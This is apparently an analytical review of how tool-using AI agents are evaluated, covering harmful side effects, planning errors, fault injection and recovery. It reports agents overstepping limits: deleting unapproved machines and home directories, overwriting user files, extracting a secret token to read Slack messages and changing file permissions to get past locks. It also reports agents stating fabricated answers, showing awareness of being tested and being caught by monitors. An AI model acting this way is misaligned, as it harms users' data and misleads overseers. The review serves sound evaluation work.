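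The agent had to diagnose software problems using logs, metrics, configuration files and code, with a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. The study tested one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is tiny by current standards, on eight tasks with three random seeds. It excluded 12 runs that timed out, leaving 276.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
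| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid calls that didn't help | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas cut malformed tool calls by 31%, but the agent never completed a task. With schemas, it spent 6.75 steps per run on malformed or useless calls, out of an average limit of seven. It wasted nearly every step under either kind of tool description, and schemas mainly replaced malformed calls with useless ones.

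The number of useless valid calls tripled partly because fewer calls were malformed, and only well-formed calls can be judged for usefulness. The paper defines its error rates per call but reports counts per run. If the agent made seven calls per run, the share of valid calls that were useless rose from about 58% with prose to about 92% with schemas, which is much less than a threefold increase.

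The study is decent evidence that a schema helps this model get the format right, because the information was the same in each condition. It can't show whether schemas help agents finish tasks, because there were no successes and even a large benefit could go unseen. Sigdel and Baral acknowledge that their main planned comparison, success within three or five steps, was uninformative.

Detailed error messages did not change any of these averages, but a model this small may be unable to use them. Running three seeds may also add little evidence, since the model's settings were deterministic. A better test would use a stronger model that completes roughly half of the tasks, so the success rate could rise or fall.

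### Harmful side effects

A malformed call usually uses up one call from the agent's budget, while a harmful call damages or exposes something the agent should have left alone. A successful run can still contain a harmful call.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from internal use in which GPT-5.6 Sol ran well-formed commands on the wrong machines. A user had authorized the agent to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When it couldn't find them, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their active processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

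OpenAI also tested whether models could finish coding tasks without overwriting changes that belonged to the user.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and finished correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote the user's changes in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%. The combined score doesn't show this difference because Sol finished more of the remaining runs correctly. The first column is more useful to users who are concerned about their files.

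OpenAI's later test of workplace tasks separates several kinds of harm. Agents used email, messaging, sales and project management software. The tasks involved no outside attacker, as far as the description shows, but ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. Every task had a safe solution. Some agents received a confirmation policy, which tells them when to get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. This policy is on by default for users.

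| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
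| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sol's rate for unauthorized transactions is twice its rate for any harmful outcome, which is impossible if both cover the same runs. The transaction rate presumably covers only tasks that involve a transaction. Without the number of tasks in each row, it's also hard to tell how reliable a rate of 0.0% is.

The confirmation policy helped Sol a great deal but helped Astra less, because OpenAI had already trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions. The remaining 4.3% would be far too high for a shop that lets its agent issue refunds on its own. But OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rates aren't estimates of how often harm occurs in everyday use.

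### Harm on ordinary requests

A second OpenAI experiment is closer to everyday use. It used 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. OpenAI removed the final turn from each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each generate a new one, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated the severity of each new turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

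| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| 4 | None | None |

The fall from 73 to 34 is too large to be due to chance, but flags for credential searches became more common. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token without permission and used it to read Slack messages.

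These rates count one final turn per task, so the risk over a long session could be higher. The monitor can also make mistakes. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

Newer models aren't necessarily safer. GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI attributes partly to greater persistence. In late September, OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 also sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals suggests that the model recognizes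 these actions as transgressions while taking them, so reminding it of the rules may not be enough.

### Frequency and severity

The obvious way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply them and add up the results:

H = Σ f_s v_s,

where f_s is the share of tasks with harm at level s and v_s is the weight for that level. The result depends heavily on the weights. If the evaluator uses the level numbers themselves, GPT-6 Astra's minor flags contribute at least 0.136 to H and its serious flags only 0.0019. The serious flags could double and H would rise by less than 2%.

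But severity levels are only ranks. If a minor flag cost $1 to fix and a serious one cost $10,000, minor flags would cost about $0.14 per task and serious ones $6.27, so the serious ones would make up 98% of the total. Princeton's harm metric has a similar weakness because it averages severity over all violations. It is better to publish the count at each level, with the number of tasks, and to describe every serious case individually.

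Detecting rare harm also requires a large test. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a test of 500 tasks would have a 73% chance of finding no serious flags. An evaluator would need about 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an agent does no harm in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n, so 300 runs without harm are still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

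Real incidents can reveal harm that a test missed, but reports of them rarely include the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one case in which the agent cleared a database's tables and another in which an investor lost almost all the files on a Mac.

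According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), the deletions most commonly happened when Codex had full access to the computer without a sandbox. To store temporary files, the model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The Decoder reports that OpenAI knew of "a handful" of cases and called them extremely rare. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can calculate a rate without knowing how many runs used full access.

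An evaluator can test for this failure safely by giving the agent full access inside a disposable sandbox, filling the home directory with decoy files, and assigning ordinary coding tasks that need temporary storage. The harness then compares the whole file system before and after each run.

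## Planning errors

An agent can make planning errors even if every tool call is correct. A plan orders actions so that they respect dependencies, constraints and a budget. On ticket 902, looking up the order depends on reading the ticket, which contains the order number. The rule that the agent must open the photo before refunding is a constraint, because the refund tool works even if the photo hasn't been opened. The budget is 12 calls.

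| Planning error | On ticket 902 |
|---|---|
| The plan was wrong from the start | The agent plans to refund the $38 first and check the photo afterwards |
| The agent didn't follow a sound plan | It plans to open the photo, then refunds without doing so |
| It didn't revise the plan | The photo shows an intact kettle, and the agent refunds it anyway |
| It stopped too early | It issues the refund and leaves the ticket open |
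| It stopped too late | It finishes the job, then rereads the order until it runs out of calls |

An agent that plans badly and one that ignores a good plan can leave the same event log, such as one showing a refund but no photo. To distinguish them, the evaluator needs a written plan, but many agents choose one step at a time. The evaluator can solve this by asking for a plan before the first tool call, although this may change how the agent behaves. *GNNVerifier* (2026) describes software that checks such plans before the agent acts. It looks for wrong tools, missing steps and steps whose inputs don't match the outputs of earlier ones.

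### Comparing a run with one path

The simplest measurement compares the agent's tool calls with one reference path. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on maps and spatial data, checks whether the agent used the right tools in any order, whether it used them in the right order, and how closely it matched the reference path from the first step.

The table shows simple versions of these scores for three runs at ticket 902. The reference path is ticket, policy, order, photo, refund, update. The any-order score is F1, which combines the share of the agent's calls on the path with the share of the path the agent covered. The in-order score is the length of the longest series of reference steps the agent made in the right order, divided by six. The exact score counts matching steps before the first difference.

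| Run | Any order | In order | Exact | Followed the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the order before the policy | 1.00 | 5/6 | 1/6 | Yes |
| Opens the photo after the refund | 1.00 | 5/6 | 3/6 | No |
| Never opens the photo | 0.91 | 5/6 | 3/6 | No |

None of the scores separates the good run from both bad ones, and the exact score ranks the good run last. The reference path puts policy before order, which is arbitrary, and photo before refund, which is necessary, but the scores don't distinguish between these choices. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) and *DynSTEER* (2026) criticize single reference paths for penalizing valid alternatives.

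Some evaluators loosen the comparison. *GISAgentBench* (2026) compares types of operation instead of tool names, so an agent isn't penalized for choosing an equivalent tool. It also ignores read-only inspection calls, which would be a mistake for ticket 902, because opening the photo is such a call. *AuditKIT* (2026) lets the evaluator list several valid routes and scores the run against one of them. It also notes that such scores measure adherence to a path, not success.

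### All valid paths, or only the rules

A better method is to write down the dependencies and derive every valid path from them. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) does this with dependencies that people identified by hand, and rules out the paths that no longer fit after each call. It reports how often the agent completed a valid path and how often it did so with the fewest possible calls.

On ticket 902, the agent has to read the ticket first, and can then read the policy, the order and the photo in any sequence before refunding. That gives six valid sequences, and a single reference path would accept only one of them. Ten independent lookups have about 3.6 million possible sequences, so for larger tasks it's easier to store the dependencies and check each call against them.

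The graph is only as good as the evaluator's list of tools and dependencies. Building the graph from successful runs, as Sahoo and colleagues did, has a similar weakness because it misses routes that no agent has taken yet.

Alternatively, the evaluator can check only whether the run obeyed the constraints. *GroundEval* (2026) treats an answer as invalid, even if it is true, when the agent couldn't have reached it under the task's rules on access, time and cause. For ticket 902, the rules could be "photo before refund", "refund before resolved" and "at most 12 calls". Any sensible route can pass these checks, including ones the evaluator never thought of. But the checks don't show how far a failed run got, and they miss any error that nobody wrote a rule for. For the shop, I would use constraint checks for the grade and a dependency graph to diagnose failures.

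### PlanBench-XL

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) uses a graph of all valid paths to test planning in 327 retail tasks, each of which needs at least five calls. In one task, the agent gets the ID of a delivery attempt and must find which account paid for the purchase. One valid path takes eight calls, through the shipment, the order, a return, a refund and the payment records.

The agent starts without any tools. On each of up to 100 turns, it can search for tools, call one it has found, or answer. It can search by the information it has, the information it wants, or both.

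Only 185 of the benchmark's 1,665 tools are ordinary working tools. Each has five unreliable variants, such as one that returns outdated values, and the variants' descriptions disclose the problem. Together, the working tools and their variants total 1,110. The other 555 are three per working tool, which matches the replacements the benchmark uses when it blocks tools, so agents in the ordinary setting probably choose from 1,110 tools.

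To find the valid paths, the benchmark's code treats the set of information that the agent has obtained as a state, s. The agent can use tool τ only if s contains all of the tool's inputs, and the call then adds its outputs:

in(τ) ⊆ s and s′ = s ∪ out(τ).

The code works backward from the requested information to find every minimal set of tools that can produce it, then lists every order in which the agent could call them.

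| Model | Accuracy | Invalid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 18.0% |

The margin of error is about 5 points for the stronger models. More than half of GPT-5.4-Mini's calls were invalid, so its low score reflects more than wrong path choices. The invalid calls include both malformed requests and calls the agent made before it had the inputs.

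Qwen3 8B's results are the best evidence that the benchmark tests more than single steps. The model succeeded on 86% of tasks that needed only one tool call. If it did equally well on each step of a longer task, it would complete about 47% of five-step tasks (0.86⁵), but it completed none of the full tasks.

### Drifting off the path

Liu and colleagues then examined failed runs by four of the models. They define a progress call as one that produces new information needed by at least one valid path. The most common failure was what they call "irrecoverable drift", in which the agent makes progress, then makes a call that doesn't help, and never makes progress again. It accounted for 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

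In 78.0% of cases where a failed run made an unhelpful call, the agent had already found a tool that would have advanced the task. This is strong evidence that these agents often struggled to choose the right tool, rather than to find one. Liu and colleagues also suggest that agents favor recently found tools, which accounted for 74.1% of the unhelpful calls. This explanation is weaker because in about 55% of the cases where a useful tool was available, that tool was also recently found, and the paper doesn't report how often a randomly chosen tool would have been.

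A bigger problem is that the claim that agents rarely recover from drift is based only on failed runs. Only 3.0% of failures involved an agent that got back on a valid path and still failed, but this figure leaves out agents that recovered fully and succeeded. Suppose 100 runs drift, of which 50 recover and succeed, 3 recover partly and fail, and 47 never make progress again. The agents got back on track in 53% of the runs, but in only 6% of the failures. To measure recovery, Liu and colleagues would have to count drift in successful runs as well.

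Some of these failures still produced the right answer. In the paper's main example of drift, the user asked for a payment method ID, and the agent looked up the customer's default payment method instead of the one used for the purchase. The two happened to be the same, so the agent returned the correct ID, "pm_9001". The grader failed the run because the agent had never obtained the right type of information. This seems fair, for the same reason that a refund issued without opening the photo shouldn't count as a clean success. But it means that "accuracy" here covers more than whether the answer is right.

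The models also ended their failed runs differently. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its failures (excluding formatting errors), although the prompt stated that a solution existed. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without success in 90.8% of its failures. Llama 3.3 70B answered with a wrong value in 81.7% of its failures.

### Blocking a needed tool

In the blocking tests, a search that would have returned a needed tool returns replacements instead. One gives an error, one gives a wrong value without warning, and one does something related but different. At least one valid path always remains, and the same tools are blocked for every model.

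GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to around 30% when blocking left roughly one path, and to 11.4% when only the longest path remained. Replacements that silently returned wrong values were the most harmful. Agents passed such a value to a later call in 42.2% of cases, but never passed on an error message.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents were stopping too early. Whenever an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, they told it the answer seemed wrong and asked it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models gained less than 5 points. Stopping early is therefore probably more a result of failure than a cause of it, at least when tools are blocked. By the time GPT-5.4 stops, it has usually lost the path to the answer, and extra turns rarely help it find another.

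### ComplexMCP

PlanBench-XL mostly tests chains of lookups. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that also change things. It has 315 tools, built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. About half of the tools belong to seven simulated apps, including ones for messaging, shopping, flights and stock trading. A seed determines the starting data and any tool failures.

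There are 47 handwritten tasks, and the hardest take more than 60 calls. The grader compares the final state with the correct one and calculates

R_c = M/T and R_b = M_b/T,

where T is the number of changes the task requires, M is the number the agent made correctly, and M_b is the number of things it changed but should have left alone. A run succeeds only if R_c is 1 and R_b is 0.

Li and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. These are some of the results:

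| | Success rate | Required changes made | Successful calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 97.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7% | 81.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 75.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 25.6% | 18.7 |

With only 47 tasks, the differences between the leading models could be due to chance, but the gap between them and the three volunteers is much too large for that. The models in this table saw the descriptions of all the tools. When Gemini 3 Flash had to search for tools instead, its success rate fell to 36.9%. A search for "send a message" may not find the tool for unblocking the recipient, which the agent might need to use first.

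### Do agents assume an empty starting state?

Li and colleagues report that agents often act as if the environment were empty, a tendency they call "clean-slate" bias. For example, an agent adds an item to a shopping cart that already contains a banana, then checks out without inspecting the cart and buys both.

One of the published logs shows a similar mistake. A user asks Gemini 3 Flash to book a flight, among other errands. The account already has an unpaid booking for Carl Lee, but the agent never checks the existing bookings. It finds Carl Lee in the list of passengers, books the new seat in his name, and pays for every booking in the account.

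The agent skipped a check, but we can't tell from the log whether it assumed there were no other bookings. It looked at the passenger list, and in another published log the same model reviewed its shopping cart before paying. It may not have realized that checking out would pay for everything, or it may not have considered older bookings at all. An evaluator could test for the assumption by having the booking tool return the message "you now have two unpaid bookings". If the agent's only mistake was assuming there were no other bookings, it should then investigate. If it still paid for both, that assumption wouldn't explain the error.

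The reference solution for this task is also flawed because it deletes Carl Lee's booking, although the user never asked for that. A careful human assistant would probably ask first.

### Do agents give up after a passing error?

Li and colleagues also describe "strategic defeatism", in which an agent abandons a task after a temporary error and rationalizes the failure. They attribute GPT-5.1's low score to this. In their example, the agent tries to like a post and gets a network error message with an instruction to try again. It reports that it couldn't complete the action and stops. The reference solution is to speed up the network with a tool and then try again.

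The agent clearly stopped too early, but the log contains no reasoning that would reveal a motive. The agent's report was also honest, so "rationalizes" seems too strong.

The averages suggest that giving up after errors can't explain most of GPT-5.1's failures. It had about 0.31 failed calls and 0.02 malformed ones per task, or roughly 16 in total over 47 tasks, and it failed about 38 of the tasks. Even if every bad call had happened in a different failed task, at least 22 of the failures would have involved no bad call at all. (This assumes that the count of failed calls includes network errors, which fits the paper's definition.)

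GPT-5.1 made fewer than three successful calls per task, while people needed about ten, so it seems to have stopped early whether or not anything went wrong. It might have ended with a question to the user that nobody answered, or with a partial result. Since the seed controls the failures, Li and colleagues could rerun the same tasks with the failures switched off. If GPT-5.1's success rate barely rose, the failures would explain little of its low score.

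## Recovery from tool failures

An evaluator can rerun a task without its tool failures only if the harness controls those failures. Fault injection provides this control. The evaluator deliberately makes a tool fail in a known way and observes what the agent does next. On ticket 902, the harness might make the refund tool time out once, stop working for the rest of the run, or report a refund that it never issued. An agent that handles one of these faults well can handle another very badly.

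### How to inject a fault

Tests of recovery usually inject faults between the agent and its tools. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built MCP-Injector, a program that does this for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments and decides whether to inject a fault. It then forwards, delays, blocks or alters the exchange, and logs what it did. Neither the agent nor the tool needs any changes.

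The evaluator also has to choose what triggers the fault. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) makes a random share of calls fail, about 15–20% at the medium setting. This resembles an unreliable network, but two agents may encounter different numbers of faults. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) instead specifies a tool, and sometimes part of its arguments, and makes the first matching call fail, so every agent that makes the call encounters the same fault at the same point.

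If a benchmark makes one specific tool fail, an agent can avoid the failure by using a different one. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, solve this in their benchmark, ToolMaze, by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools. The first tool the agent calls from the group fails, and the others keep working.

The next choice is how long the fault lasts. A transient fault clears after one call or a short time, a permanent fault recurs on every call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. Retrying is the right response to a transient fault but wastes calls when the fault is permanent.

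Finally, the fault can be explicit or silent. An explicit fault returns an error message, while a silent one returns what looks like a normal response. A silent fault is a fair test only if the agent can notice it. If the order tool gives the wrong price for the kettle and no other record has the right one, no agent can pass. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts a fault only if the agent could use its normal tools to find contrary evidence before first relying on the false information. For example, if the refund tool reports success without issuing a refund, the agent can read order 4471 and see that nothing has changed.

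In 44 of the 1,191 faulted runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of those runs, and afterwards in the other 27. Only the 17 can show an agent relying on a false result despite having seen evidence against it.

Holding everything except the fault constant also helps. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool response in a normal run, then replays the run with one response changed. It sends calls to the live tools only after the agent departs from its original path. A developer can then apply a fix and test it against the same fault.

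### Measuring recovery

The recovery rate is

recovery rate = runs that recovered / runs that met the fault.

Measured recovery depends heavily on which runs are counted. Suppose an agent normally succeeds on 90% of tickets. An evaluator turns on fault injection for 100 runs, but faults occur in only 20 of them, and the agent recovers in 5 of those. It also succeeds in 72 of the 80 runs without faults. Its overall success rate is 77%, which seems fairly robust because it is 86% of the normal rate, but the agent recovered in only 25% of the runs where a fault occurred.

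In the MCP-Injector experiment, no fault occurred in 55 (12.2%) of the 450 runs with faults switched on. In 17 of those 55, the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. One agent worked out a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Excluding all 55 runs increases the average drop in task score from 60% to 67%.

An injected fault can also fire without changing anything. One of the faults Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford used cuts a tool's response short, but in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, there was nothing to cut. An agent should therefore count as having met a fault only if it received a changed response or an error.

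Counting only runs with a fault creates a smaller problem, because agents that make more calls encounter more faults. The evaluator should report the share of runs with a fault and the success rate over all runs. The evaluator should also run the same tasks without faults, since an agent that fails 30% of them under those conditions will fail some runs with faults for unrelated reasons.

Recovery cost measures how much work the agent wasted. For a run that met the fault and succeeded, ToolMaze defines it as

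cost = 1 − c*/c,

where c is the number of tool calls the agent made after the fault and c* is the smallest number that would have been enough. Suppose the refund request times out and the shortest way to finish takes three calls: check the order, issue the refund and update the ticket. An agent that takes six calls has a recovery cost of 0.5. A run that fails after meeting the fault has a cost of 1.

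Zhu and colleagues divide the total cost by the number of all runs, so runs that never encountered the fault count as zero. If half of an agent's runs encounter a fault and those runs cost 0.6 on average, the published figure is 0.3. The formula also gives failed runs the maximum cost, so the reported rise in cost as recovery falls is almost guaranteed.

Time to recovery is the time from the fault until the environment reaches the correct state. In the earlier log of ticket 902, the fault occurred at 0:25, and the agent received the error at 0:55. If the agent had then issued the refund at 1:05, recovery would have taken 40 seconds, including 30 seconds waiting for the timeout. Time to recovery can be measured only for runs that recover, so an agent that recovers only from easy faults can look fast. The metric is therefore useful only alongside the recovery rate.

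### Explicit and silent faults

ToolMaze has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four fault types: explicit temporary, explicit permanent, silent temporary and silent permanent. Nine models attempted all the tasks, with at most 25 steps per task. The agents received either a standard prompt or one that warned them about tool failures.

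Here, an agent recovers if it retries a temporary fault, finds another route around a permanent one, or correctly stops when no route exists. This is broader than reaching a correct final state. With the warning, the average recovery rates were:

| | Fault clears after the first call | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The average recovery rate is 59.8% for explicit faults and 22.6% for silent ones. The drop of "around 37%" given in the paper's abstract is in percentage points, and the relative drop is 62%. For explicit faults, persistence matters about as much, with permanent faults lowering recovery by 43 points. It matters less for silent faults, mainly because recovery from those is already so low.

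The silent faults were detectable. They included missing fields, irrelevant responses, contradictions and impossible values, such as a negative number of items in stock. Agents would probably do even worse with a wrong value that looks reasonable.

The warning helped a lot for some models. These are the success rates for two of them:

| | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
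|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warning | | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard prompt | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warning | | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

The warning also includes instructions to check whether the returned data make sense and to stop and report if a step is impossible, along with a note that other tools may work. A quarter of the tasks have only one route, so stopping is the correct response to a permanent fault in those tasks. The standard prompt doesn't include the instruction to stop, and it requires the agent to complete every part of the task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling agents how they will be graded.

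The agents also received the warning only on tasks that contained a fault, so the experiment can't show whether the warning makes them reject good data or abandon tasks they could have finished. An evaluator could test this by giving the warning on the fault-free tasks.

### Wrong answers stated as fact

When a tool failure stops an agent from finishing a task, users would much rather have the task left open than get a confident wrong answer. Kaynar and colleagues measured both outcomes with RetryRealistic, a sandbox with real files, real databases and a local web server. It has 30 tasks and nine kinds of fault. Timeouts, network errors and database locks clear on a retry half of the time. The other six faults are permanent, but every task has another way to reach the answer.

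Four agents made 2,100 runs with faults switched on, but in 118 of those runs the agent encountered no fault. A model graded each answer against the known correct answer. An answer counts as fabricated if it states a wrong or unsupported value. It counts as an honest failure if the agent reports a problem or gives no result.

| Agent's model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
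| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku and DeepSeek recovered about equally often, but Claude Haiku gave more than three times as many fabricated answers, a difference that the recovery rate alone doesn't show. The Llama agents' low scores are harder to interpret because they include tasks those agents might have failed even if the tools had worked.

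The results also vary by fault:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Sign-in required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

One agent received truncated data containing only half of the rows. It added these up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a strong word for this, since the agent didn't invent anything, but the answer still misleads the reader.

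The 38.3% rate probably understates how often truncated data leads to a wrong answer. Truncation changed the response in only 223 of the 324 runs assigned to it. If all the fabricated answers came from those runs, the rate among them would be 56%.

A separate experiment gives good evidence that what a failed tool call returns affects how often agents fabricate answers. Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in the same place and varied what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received an empty result, and 16.0% when the tool said the data were unavailable. The paper's claim that the type of fault "governs" how agents fail is too strong, because fault type explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model about 4%, leaving most of it unexplained.

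The result for permission errors depends on whether the sandbox lets agents change a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted the usual ban on this, DeepSeek's success on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. In the shop's systems, an agent that gives itself access to a locked file may have broken a rule, so an evaluator has to decide in advance whether this counts as recovery or tool misuse.

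Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. Once an error appears, a second, stronger model reads each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code checks whether the values in it appear in the tool responses and recalculates simple totals. Finally, the second model checks whether the agent answered the right question. A rejected answer goes back to the agent for one revision.

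The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. It did little about truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. No error appeared in most of those runs, so the monitor never intervened. A total calculated from half of the rows also agrees with the rows that the agent received, so a check would need outside information to catch the problem, such as the number of rows the table should have. Song and colleagues' medical tool reports such a count, the total number of patient records.

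Telling agents never to make up data also reduced the overall fabrication rate to 13.7%, but didn't reduce fabrication when data was truncated. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction.

### Does a larger model recover better?

Iannillo and colleagues tested two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 25 tasks in three scaffolds. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also completed slightly fewer tasks under faults (91.1% compared with 95.6%), though that difference could be due to chance.

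Two models from one family are too few to support the paper's broad conclusion that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance", and the margin of error is wide enough to hide a moderate advantage for either. ToolMaze's results for six open models suggest that size helps recovery a little, though those models also differ in much more than size. A tenfold increase in size is associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery.

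### Why the studies disagree

Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents scored near the maximum for fault tolerance, while ToolMaze, RetryRealistic and MCP-Injector found large losses. The studies differ in several ways.

| Study | Faults that reach the agent | Does a retry help? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | About 2% of calls, mostly explicit errors | Usually | Most agents keep nearly all of their normal accuracy |
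| Gupta, ReliabilityBench | About 15–20% of calls, explicit and silent | Usually | Success falls by 7.5 to 10 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, ToolMaze | Chosen tools, half of the faults silent | In half of the conditions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from 77% to 22% on average without a warning |
| Kaynar and colleagues, RetryRealistic | A chosen call, mostly explicit errors | For three of nine faults | 19–68% correct |
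| Iannillo and colleagues, MCP-Injector | Drawn from reported bugs, 19% silently wrong data | Rarely, since 91% are permanent | Task score falls by 60% |

One explanation is that few of Princeton's runs contained a fault. If 2.1% of calls fail and an agent makes ten calls per run, about 19% of its runs will contain a fault. An agent that never recovered from a fault would still keep about 81% of its normal accuracy.

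ReliabilityBench has a milder version of this problem. At least 120 of its main agent's runs had faults switched on, but the agent met only 47 explicit faults, so most runs had none. It recovered from 38 of the 47 (81%). The software decides at random on each call whether to inject a fault, so repeating a failed call usually works. A more elaborate agent that reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 faults (67%) and made 1.8 extra calls per fault instead of 1.2. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that reflection helped.

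Recovery also depends on the kind of fault. ToolMaze shows this most clearly because it tests the same models on the same tasks with different faults. For explicit, temporary faults, Princeton's ratio of accuracy with faults to normal accuracy is 0.97 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without a warning and 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one. These ratios are as high as Princeton's. For explicit, permanent faults, the same two agents have ratios of about 0.50 and 0.52. For silent, permanent faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a ratio of 0.33 with the warning and 0.08 without it.

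AgentCheck supports the distinction between explicit and silent faults. Its five agents passed 92% of tests with failing tools but only 48% of tests with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or missing data. An agent can pass many of the failing-tool tests just by reporting the error, so the 92% measures honest handling more than completed work. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. Its pass rate on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 because a retry returns the same old value.

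Differences between models matter, as the results for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek show, but they can't explain most of the disagreement. GPT-5.5 appears in both Princeton's tests and ToolMaze, and in ToolMaze its success rate fell from 70.0% without faults to 31.2% with them.

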